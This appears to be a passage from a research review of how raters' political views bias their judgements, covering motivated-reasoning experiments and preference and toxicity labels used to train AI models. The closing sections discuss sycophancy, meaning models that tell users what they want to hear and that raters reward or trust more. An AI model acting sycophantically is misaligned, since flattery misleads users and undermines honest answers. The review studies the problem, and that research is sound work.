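The average r was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that chance could easily explain. Baron and Jost think the design of the experiments built in this symmetry. The researchers chose their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing the two sides, and Baron and Jost say these choices avoided asymmetries. If experimenters pick topics on which both sides have equally strong opinions, and real political disagreements are less balanced, then the similar results partly reflect the choice of topics.

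Ditto replies that a fair comparison has to give both sides the same motive and opportunity to be biased. Equally strong opinions would not guarantee equal bias. For example, Democrats might have judged a policy on its content while Republicans went by the party label, and the experiments would have detected that. Most of the researchers had little reason to aim for equal results because they weren't comparing the two sides, and only 11 of the 48 eligible articles contained enough information to do so. Ditto adds that a mostly liberal profession could just as easily have ended up favouring topics that hide liberal bias, and that nobody could draw up a representative list of political opinions.

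Ditto's reply seems right that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased when they face equally unwelcome facts. But in real rating tasks, one side may meet unwelcome facts more often, and its raters would then make more errors without being any more biased.

Survey evidence from Europe supports the same conclusion. In *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, Rekker (2025) analysed how far 5,306 people in ten countries trusted six scientific claims. Two claims conflicted with right-wing ideology (for example, that climate change is human-made), two conflicted with left-wing ideology (for example, that genetically modified food is safe), and two were neutral. People on the right trusted science less in general. After adjusting for this, Rekker found that left and right were similarly prone to reject claims that went against their ideology. A critic could object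 that group loyalty may itself cause the general distrust, in which case the adjustment removes part of the asymmetry the study is supposed to test. Either way, the general distrust matters to developers because it would affect the labels they collect.

### Headlines, true and false

Judging whether a news headline is true resembles fact-checking a chatbot's answer more closely than rating a death-penalty study does. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements. They were right 68% of the time.

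People showed a clear response bias in favour of headlines that suited their politics (0.29 on the bell-curve scale used for d′, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.37). There was no credible effect on discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The estimate of 0.10 suggested slightly better discrimination when people liked the headline, but its interval just included zero. Political identity seems to make people too trusting of welcome claims and too suspicious of unwelcome ones, without making them worse at telling true from false.

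Republicans were noticeably worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones, but the two parties did not credibly differ in how much a headline's fit with their politics swayed them. This is what one would expect if both sides are equally biased but start with information of different quality.

Sultan and colleagues also found that congruence had a larger effect on people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking. These people were much better at telling true from false, so they made fewer errors overall even though politics swayed them more. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the finding because the extra effect is modest and some large studies have not found it.

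Sultan and colleagues accept that the effect of congruence could be partly, or even wholly, due to familiarity rather than politics. Familiar headlines seem truer, and people have probably seen more of the headlines that suit their side. In the six experiments that asked about familiarity, its effect on response bias was 1.03, more than three times the effect of congruence. Raters usually haven't seen a chatbot's exact answer before, though they may have seen its talking points.

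### Cues about who is speaking

In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that people generally find misinformation more believable when it comes from their own group. Conservatives rated false claims from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse was true for liberal sources, apparently because people consider sources on their own side more credible. This could reflect loyalty or the sincere trust that Tappin and colleagues warned about. The consensus statement also cites evidence that Americans more readily believe false stories that criticise the other party than ones that criticise their own.

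A chatbot's answer doesn't normally carry a party label, but this gives limited protection against partisan bias. In Ditto and colleagues' meta-analysis, the bias was about as large when experimenters changed the content (average r = 0.24) as when they changed the source (average r = 0.25). An answer can also introduce a partisan source by quoting a senator or citing a think tank. But people need some cues to judge well. Sultan and colleagues found that participants told true headlines from false ones considerably better when they could see where a headline came from, and Republicans improved the most.

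### What this means in a hundred labels

If ratings follow a bell curve and a rater approves everything above the middle, a correlation of 0.245 means the rater approves about 60% of the items that suit their side and about 40% of those that don't. With the unpublished experiments' average correlation of 0.14, the figures would be 56% and 44%. At the top of the range that Ditto and colleagues consider likely, they would be 71% and 29%.

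An effect of 0.29 means that people call about 10 more headlines in every hundred true when the headlines fit their politics than when they conflict with them. By the same calculation, the difference is about 8 in every hundred for people somewhat below average in analytical thinking and about 11 for people somewhat above average.

Researchers who test people with tables of data report how many read the table correctly, so these results need no conversion. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people in Britain a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Participants read it more accurately when the right answer suited their ideology. Gustafsson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Lind and colleagues (2022), in which 69.3% read the table correctly when the answer was welcome and 50.5% when it was not. The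 gap in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* is about half as large, at 9.3 points.

| What people judged | Evidence | Difference per 100 judgements, welcome against unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Whether protesters blocked pedestrians | Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues | 31 to 35 |
| Quality or acceptability of matched information | Ditto and colleagues | about 20 |
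| What one table of data shows | Lind and colleagues | 19 |
| Whether a headline is true | Sultan and colleagues | about 10 |
| What tables on several topics show | *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* | 9 |

These are differences between an item that helps the rater's side and one that hurts it. The difference between either item and a neutral one would be about half as large.

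Most preference labels are comparisons, which need a slightly different calculation. If two answers are equally good and one suits the rater's politics, an r of 0.245 implies that the rater would choose that one about 64% of the time instead of 50%, treating the two ratings as independent. The true figure could be higher, because comparing answers side by side removes the noise that comes from some raters being harsher than others. The bias would have less effect if the answers clearly differed in quality. If one were better by two standard deviations, the rater would pick it about 96% of the time when it suited their politics and 85% when the other answer did.

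All of this applies only to political items. If 5% of the items in a dataset are political, changing 20% of the labels on those items changes only 1% of labels overall. But the changed labels could be a large share of the dataset's labels on gun control.

### How rating a chatbot differs from these experiments

Experimenters choose provocative materials and often select people who are easy to provoke. Lord, Ross and Lepper used fewer than a third of the students they surveyed. Sultan and colleagues had to leave out independents, who are a large group in the United States. An ordinary pool of raters will contain more people who don't care much about the issue, which should make the average effect smaller.

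A headline also makes one short claim, while a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs with qualifications. The rater has to consider the answer's tone and usefulness as well as its accuracy, so politics is one influence among many. The rater usually compares two answers to the same question from the same model. If both lean the same way, or neither leans at all, a partisan rater has no political reason to prefer one. The experiments are a better guide to pairs in which the answers lean in different directions.

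The mix of true and false claims also matters. Nearly all the headline experiments used half of each, so the leaning led people both to believe welcome falsehoods and to reject unwelcome truths. A good model's factual claims are mostly true, so trusting the welcome ones too readily would do little damage. The harm would come mainly from raters marking down accurate answers they didn't want to hear.

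None of these differences is very reassuring when raters have to decide whether something counts as threatening, harassing or harmful. Those judgements resemble the ones in the protest experiment, which has the largest gap in the table even though its viewers had a legal definition to apply.

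## Are skilled reasoners and experts less biased, or more?

A developer worried about partisan labels might try to hire better raters, such as people who are good with numbers, think things through or know the subject. Kahan's experiment with the gun-control table suggests that this could backfire, because the participants who were best with numbers disagreed most along party lines. But most of the researchers who repeated the experiment, including the team with the best sample, did not find this. Skilled people make fewer mistakes, but their skill seems to have little effect on which way they lean.

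### A table that misleads at a glance

In the fictional study that Kahan and colleagues used, researchers had counted how many cities with and without a handgun ban saw crime rise or fall over the next year. One version of the results looked like this:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in a larger share of the cities without a ban (107 of 128) than of the cities with one (223 of 298). Most people misread a table like this because they take one of two shortcuts. Some compare the 223 with the 75 beside it and conclude that crime mostly rises under a ban, which leaves out the cities without one. Others compare the 223 with the 107 below it and conclude that bans make crime rise in more places, but they overlook that the table covers more than twice as many cities with a ban as without.

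The right comparison is between the shares of cities where crime rose. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128). So crime was less likely to rise in cities with a ban, and the table supports the position most Democrats hold.

The researchers reversed the right answer by swapping the two column headings and leaving the numbers alone. In that version, crime *fell* in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the others, so the table was evidence against the ban, even though at a quick glance it seemed to show that the ban worked. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about a skin cream, so that the researchers could measure how well people did when politics wasn't involved. Participants only had to say which conclusion the results supported, so the right answer didn't depend on what they believed about guns.

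### The claim that numerate people polarise most

The 1,111 American adults in the experiment also took a nine-question numeracy test and got 3.7 questions right on average. They found the tables very hard, and 59% gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. More numerate people did much better on the skin-cream table, but only about the top tenth were reliable, and 75% of them got it right. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on it.

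On the gun table, numeracy mainly helped people who liked the right answer. The figures below compare partisans who got seven numeracy questions right with partisans from the same side who got three. Each figure is how many percentage points more likely the higher scorers were to read the table correctly.

| | Right answer welcome | Right answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
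| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

The partisan gap was wider among more numerate people. Partisans who would welcome the correct reading were more likely to find it than partisans who wouldn't, by 25 percentage points among those who got three numeracy questions right and by 45 points among those who got seven right.

Kahan and colleagues take this as support for the identity-protection account. If it makes sense for an individual to go along with their group, people with stronger reasoning skills should be better at doing so. Kahan and colleagues therefore doubt that more science education would end disputes like the one over gun control, though they think it is valuable for other reasons.

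On unwelcome tables, the numerate participants did no worse than the others, and possibly a little better, but they didn't have the large advantage they had on welcome ones. So even if the result is right, a developer has no reason to prefer innumerate raters, who would make more mistakes on welcome tables and at least as many on unwelcome ones. The result does imply that a numerate rater's remaining mistakes would fall more heavily on items that go against the rater's own side.

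The estimate was also imprecise. The gap was 20 points larger among the more numerate than among the less numerate, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Politics wasn't the only influence on people's answers. A participant with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that bans went with rising crime than when it showed falling crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a gun ban not to work.

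### The replication record

Psychologists call the idea that numerate people use their skill selectively *motivated numeracy*, but they differ on what counts as replicating it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found that people's outlooks affected how well they read a table about immigration policy. They report reproducing the effect, although the gap was no bigger among numerate participants. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found much the same pattern among students at Brown University, with a partisan gap of 25 points for the more numerate and 26 for the less numerate, but report failing to reproduce the effect. Anyone counting replications therefore has to check whether the researchers mean the partisan gap itself or its growth with numeracy.

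Connor and colleagues report that Kahan and Peters (2017) replicated the original experiment, and that Nurse and Grant (2019) found the same pattern when Australians read tables about climate change. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, did not find it in Americans reading about the pandemic. Reports differ on what Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, for which they published their analysis plan in advance. Maguire and colleagues, who include Persson, say the replication found no evidence that numeracy makes the bias worse. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the replication's results as mixed.

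Before adding their own experiment, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success (Nurse and Grant), six failures and three mixed results. The failures include an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) on how numeracy and problem difficulty affect people's reading of political data.

| Experiment | People and topic | Did the partisan gap grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans, gun control | Yes |
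| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 people from varied backgrounds, same task | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians, climate change | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 76 students, mainly guns, police training and affirmative action | No |
| Baker and colleagues | Political data problems of varying difficulty | No |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British, immigration | No |
| Persson and colleagues | Preregistered repeat of the original | No or mixed |
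| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans, COVID-19 | No, and no gap at all |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans, five topics | No |

Connor and colleagues also count two American experiments from 2018, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, as successful replications. Stagnaro and colleagues mention neither experiment.

Maguire and colleagues are unusual in finding no partisan gap. In October 2020, Democrats and Republicans were equally accurate at reading tables about lockdowns, masks, vaccines and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. But their expectations had a large effect. One table, which the researchers intended to be politically neutral, compared how often patients with COVID-19 and patients with flu had a dry cough. When the table showed that the cough was more common with COVID-19, 84% of people read it correctly. When it showed the opposite, 91% read it wrongly,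 presumably because they had heard that a dry cough was a symptom of COVID-19. This 75-point difference in accuracy on a nonpolitical question is larger than the 45-point gap among Kahan's numerate partisans.

Their experiment is weaker evidence about skill. Numeracy didn't predict who would read the COVID-19 tables correctly, which is surprising for a problem that needs arithmetic. Perhaps few participants attempted the arithmetic. If so, the researchers couldn't have learned how numerate people use their ability.

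### Were the samples good enough?

Kahan objected early on to talk of failed replications. In an August 2017 email to Sloman and Ballarini, he complained that their sample differed from his in size and in how much its members varied in numeracy and politics. The blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprints the email. Mark Brandt made a similar case in a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Only 1% of the Brown students were conservative, and each student judged several tables, whereas Kahan's participants judged one each.

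This seems fair. Ballarini and Sloman themselves say their sample may have been too small, and they could use only 55 of the 76 students in their main analysis. The students also averaged 6.25 out of nine on a similar numeracy test, so many of the "less numerate" ones would have been well above average in Kahan's sample.

The objection applies to some of the larger experiments too. To find out whether a gap grows with numeracy, a researcher has to estimate it separately for the more and less numerate halves of the sample and compare the two. This takes about four times as many people as estimating the overall gap with the same precision. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746, and about half of those saw the skin-cream table. By a rough calculation, their margin of error for the growth in the gap was about 20 points, so they could easily have missed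 an effect as large as Kahan's. (The same calculation gives a margin of about 17 points for Kahan's own experiment, close to the 16 that he and his colleagues report.) All of Connor and colleagues' participants also spent ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table, which may have changed how they read it.

Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needs a large sample that represents ordinary Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as Kahan had. They used a panel that samples Americans at random instead of relying on volunteers, and one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. Each person gave their position on one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes), took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table with the original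 numbers.

The bias was still there, as the 9.3-point gap mentioned earlier shows. Numerate people did better than others, by about as much when they disliked the answer as when they liked it. A given difference in numeracy went with an advantage of 11.1 points when the right answer was welcome and 11.0 when it was unwelcome. If Kahan was right, the interaction between numeracy and political fit should have been large, but it was β = 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point. With this many people, the margin of error is roughly 8 points, so it is very unlikely that the gap grew by 20 points with numeracy.

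On gun control, the original topic, the pattern seemed to reverse. The partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and only 2 points among the more numerate half. But only about a fifth of the participants saw each topic, and the difference could be due to chance. The results looked at all like Kahan's only on taxation, and that could also be due to chance.

The partisan bias itself replicated, but the claim that skill makes it worse did not. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about the topic, the partisan gap shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs, at least as they measured them, explain little of it. They also found little support for the idea that skill makes people less biased, since numerate people had the same gap as everyone else across the five topics.

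### Careful thinkers and political headlines

Numeracy is only one kind of skill, and raters do more than read tables. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) used 15 measures of personality and thinking style. In one study, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged whether 80 political headlines were true. In a second, 222 people, mostly in Britain, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. The measures included the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

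The researchers measured how well each person told true claims from false ones (d′) and how much more readily the person accepted claims that suited their own views (*myside bias*). People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test tended to have a higher d′ in both studies, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.32. But the test didn't reliably predict myside bias. The correlations were 0.11 in one study and −0.12 in the other, and neither was clearly different from zero.

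Actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to consider evidence against one's own opinions, was also associated with a higher d′ in both studies. People who scored highly on it were not reliably less biased, although psychologists originally thought of it as an antidote to myside bias. In the first study they were slightly *more* biased, but not after the researchers controlled for party.

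None of the 15 traits reliably predicted myside bias across both studies, including how closely people identified with others who shared their views. This fits poorly with the identity-protection account, because people who identify strongly with their own side should have the most to protect. But with only a few hundred participants, the researchers could have missed weak relationships, and a questionnaire about "people who share my views" may not measure what someone would lose by falling out with their friends.

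These participants resemble raters more closely than most people in psychology experiments do. Hubeny and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. They accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on previous work, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The average myside bias on political headlines was still 0.66, which means people called roughly 20 to 25 more headlines in every hundred true when the headlines suited their side. Requiring a good work record and checking for attention may well remove careless raters, but those who remain are clearly still biased.

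Other evidence also doesn't suggest that skilled reasoners are less biased. Sultan and colleagues' pooled analysis found that politics swayed analytical thinkers slightly more than other people, and Stolp and colleagues found that education was essentially unrelated to the strength of the bias. The disagreement is over whether good reasoners are as biased as other people or somewhat more biased.

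### Judges and lawyers

Professional training might affect bias differently than general reasoning ability does. Lawyers spend years learning which details of a case matter, a trained perception that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this perception protects people from political bias by giving legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

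The researchers designed the problems to trigger political bias. In one, participants decided whether people had broken a law against littering. The accused were construction workers in one version and people helping immigrants in the other. Members of the public answered differently depending on their cultural outlook. Law students showed a modestly weaker form of the same tendency, but judges and lawyers did not show it. Among lawyers with a hierarchical and individualist outlook (roughly, conservatives who favour free markets), 33% thought that the construction workers had broken the law and 40% thought that the people helping immigrants had. That difference is weak evidence of bias, because only some of the 217 lawyers in the sample had this outlook.

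The same judges divided along cultural lines over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgement protects people from identity-protective reasoning, but only within their own field. This would explain how expertise could reduce bias even though general reasoning ability doesn't.

The evidence that judges lose this protection outside the law is weaker than the evidence that they have it in legal work. The researchers used outcome switching on the legal problems, but on climate change and marijuana they only asked how serious the risks were. Judges could disagree about that simply because they hold different beliefs. A fairer comparison would give judges something like the gun-control table.

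A comparison between students and judges also cannot show that training causes the difference between them. People who are good at setting their politics aside may be more likely to stay in the law and become judges. Judges know that higher courts can overturn their decisions, and this may have made them more cautious in the experiment.

The results are still fairly promising for developers. A rater who decides whether a post breaks a written harassment policy is doing something similar to interpreting a statute, and with enough practice might learn to judge posts only by the policy. But the law students were only modestly less biased than the public, so an afternoon of training on a company's policy probably isn't enough. The protest experiment showed that a legal definition isn't enough either.

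### Scientists

Researchers who study a political subject are experts in it, but their results can still line up with their politics. Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers had answered a question about whether immigration laws should be stricter or more relaxed.

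The teams ran 1,253 statistical models between them, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it.

A team could get either result without misreading the data, because turning a large dataset into an estimate involves many choices, such as how to measure immigration and which other influences to adjust for. Borjas and Breznau trace the political pattern in the results to these choices. The participants also scored one another's methods, and teams with strong views in either direction tended to get lower scores. So other experts could detect some of the weakness by looking at a team's methods.

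Borjas and Breznau did not assign researchers their opinions at random, so something correlated with those opinions, such as academic discipline, may explain part of the pattern. The experiment also had no known right answer to compare the estimates with, so it can't show which teams were wrong. Earlier research might even have given a team good reasons for both its opinion on immigration and its choice of model.

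The researchers, like the judges, were working in their own field, so expertise can't fully explain why the judges did better. One possible reason is that the judges had much less freedom. They had the text of a law and had to say whether someone had broken it. The researchers had to make a series of decisions for which their profession has no agreed rule, and a small lean in several of them could add up to a different answer.

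Expert raters would do some tasks that leave little room for political bias, such as checking whether an answer quotes the right unemployment figure. They would also judge which of two long answers gives the better account of immigration's effect on wages, which leaves a lot of room for bias because they have to weigh conflicting studies. Economists may disagree on the second task even if they agree on the first.

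### What expert raters would buy

Even if skilled raters lean as much as other people, their politics may change fewer of their labels. The imaginary rater from the section on measurement had a d′ of 1.1 and leaned by 0.29 towards accepting welcome claims and 0.29 towards rejecting unwelcome ones. The table below keeps that lean fixed and makes the rater better at telling true claims from false ones. Half of the claims in each group are true.

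| Discrimination (d′) | Labels correct | Welcome claims called true | Unwelcome claims called true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2.0 | 83% | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 3.0 | 93% | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

A rater's political leaning changes their answer only when the evidence leaves some doubt, and knowledgeable raters are in doubt less often. A developer would therefore get better labels, with less political skew, from knowledgeable raters, even if they were no less biased than anyone else.

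Stagnaro and colleagues' numerate participants didn't benefit in this way, since their gap was as wide as everyone else's. Perhaps the table was still too hard for them. In Kahan's experiment, only 57% of the top tenth in numeracy read the gun version correctly. If difficulty is the reason, a developer should choose experts who find the particular task easy, which is stricter than requiring numeracy or a degree. An epidemiologist who is excellent at judging claims about vaccines may still be as biased as other partisans about crime.

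Skilled raters may also make better use of help. Ballarini and Sloman asked some of their students to choose between competing interpretations of the data before answering. One interpretation made the correct comparison, and the others used tempting shortcuts. With this help, the more numerate students' accuracy was 68% instead of 43%, and their partisan gap was 3 points instead of 25. The less numerate students did worse with the help, at 13% accuracy instead of 28%. Their partisan gap was also smaller, at 11 points instead of 26, but accuracy that low limits how large the gap can be. These are small groups of mostly liberal students, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but the results suggest that laying out the competing arguments helps only raters who can tell which argument is right.

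Before paying for experts, a developer could give the candidates and its ordinary raters the same checkable items, with correct answers that favour each side equally often, and compare the two groups' accuracy and political lean. Research so far suggests the experts would probably be more accurate, but how much they leaned would be hard to predict from their test scores or qualifications.

This benefit disappears when the question is about values. A doctor knows more than most people about how an abortion is performed and its medical risks, but has no special authority on whether it should be legal. If a developer replaced its ordinary raters with doctors on that question, the labels would reflect the values of a small and unusual group and would be no more correct than before.

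## Do raters' politics show up in the data used to train AI models?

Raters' politics show up in their labels, most clearly when they judge whether something is offensive. It is much harder to tell whether this makes the labels wrong. Few researchers have both recorded raters' politics and asked those raters questions with known answers, so most of the direct evidence could reflect different values as easily as bias.

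### Who finds a post offensive

Developers train toxicity filters on posts that people labelled offensive or harmless. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined how far such labels depend on who gives them. They asked 641 Americans, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing.

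The more conservative raters were, the less racist (r = −0.44) and less offensive (r = −0.37) they tended to find the anti-Black posts. But more conservative raters tended to find the posts in African American English *more* offensive, so they weren't simply more lenient. Two narrower attitudes predicted the racism ratings better than politics did: racist beliefs, as measured on a scale (r = −0.57), and the belief that hate speech does harm (r = 0.53).

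In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters' attitudes still predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts, but the associations look weaker. The largest coefficient was −0.19, though the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Political leaning isn't among the associations reported for those posts.

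This is mainly evidence that raters have different values. Sap and colleagues wanted raters' own perceptions and gave them no definition of racism to apply, so a rater who found a post harmless hadn't broken any rule. Factual mistakes may still explain some of the ratings. The racist beliefs scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and someone who wrongly denies it may misjudge a post that jokes about it. The study can't separate these mistakes from differences in what people consider offensive.

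If party loyalty drove raters' labels, raters should agree with their own party much more than with everyone else. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels on 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox and MSNBC. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

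| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Republicans | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Independents | 0.208 | 0.178 |

Democrats agreed with each other slightly more than with other people, and Republicans slightly less. All these agreement figures are so low that party can account for only a small part of the disagreement. In a second set of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, Republicans also agreed with each other less than with other people (0.185 against 0.237). Some individual comments also received unexpected ratings. For example, more Republicans (78%) than Democrats (66%) called a comment offensive when it insulted Democrats over abortion and COVID-19 deaths.

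The YouTube raters also predicted what people with other politics would find offensive. Such a prediction can be wrong even if what counts as offensive is a matter of values. Democrats' predictions for Republicans agreed poorly with Republicans' actual ratings (0.127), but Republicans' ratings agreed with each other only slightly better (0.139). A Democrat's prediction was therefore nearly as good a guide to a Republican's rating as another Republican's rating was. Republicans did a little worse by this standard when they predicted for Democrats, with agreement of 0.140 compared with 0.176 among Democrats.

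### Ratings of chatbot answers

Judging a YouTube comment is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) presents one of the most detailed public records of feedback on chatbots. It covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

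Asking participants for controversial topics drew them towards abortion, the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and gender identity. PRISM would therefore be a very good place to look for partisan ratings, but the demographic questions Kirk and colleagues list don't include party or ideology. They cover age, gender, work, education, marital status, ethnicity, religion, language and country. Participants also described their values in their own words, and a researcher might be able to guess some people's politics from those descriptions.

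Even if PRISM had recorded everyone's party, partisan comparisons would be difficult. Participants wrote their own messages, so a liberal and a conservative who both asked about abortion usually asked different questions and rated different replies. Kirk and colleagues did find some clusters of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these clusters, but without an answer key, those differences can't count as errors.

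The share of controversial conversations also affected which models did well. A small open model called zephyr-7b ranked high on controversial topics but not in the unguided conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. So a developer who collects more political conversations may favour a different model, whatever the raters' politics.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recorded raters' politics in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, so participants were likely to see some objectionable ones. Conservatives rated the answers about 28% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe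 odds rather than points on the rating scale. Ali and colleagues found no political difference in ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

They then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from each side. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010). Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no detectable effect on toxicity.

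Neither the liberal nor the conservative raters were mistaken, because how emotionally aware an answer is is a matter of judgment. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to a typical liberal's than to a typical conservative's, the models trained on liberal feedback had an advantage. Still, the experiment shows that training on feedback from raters with different politics can change a model's behaviour, at least slightly.

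### Do raters reward agreement?

Raters might also favour answers that tell people what they want to hear, a tendency in models that researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

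probability that A is preferred = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much raters care about that feature, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

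Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether raters preferred it. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

This is only indirect evidence about raters' politics, because Sharma and colleagues measured whether an answer agreed with the *user in the conversation* and had no information about what the rater believed. A Republican rater who prefers a reply that flatters a Democratic user is rewarding agreement but isn't protecting a Republican identity.

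Sharma and colleagues also tested crowd workers on questions with right answers. They wrote 266 messages in which a user states a misconception, and asked the workers to choose between a reply that corrected the user and a persuasive reply that agreed. The workers couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Ignorance seems a better explanation for their errors than loyalty, because the misconceptions were presented as the user's rather than the workers' own.

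In later work, the preference for agreement looks less worrying in some datasets and more worrying in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. They used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models and vote for the better reply; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

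The table below gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

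Much of the preference for agreement therefore involves claims that deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets.

For moral or interpersonal claims, the figure was +23.4 on Chatbot Arena but only +3.4 in HH-RLHF. Voters on Chatbot Arena are the users themselves, so an answer that takes the user's side also takes the rater's side, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers only imagined having written the request. We would expect this gap if people are more generous to answers that support their own position than to those that support somebody else's. But the two datasets differ in many other ways. For instance, the answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different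 models, and the more agreeable one may also be better written. The claims may also be about personal matters, such as a quarrel with a flatmate, rather than politics.

### How partisans see the same answers

People may also mistake an answer that agrees with them for an unbiased one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If raters generally behave this way, asking them to pick the less biased of two political answers will partly measure which one they agree with.

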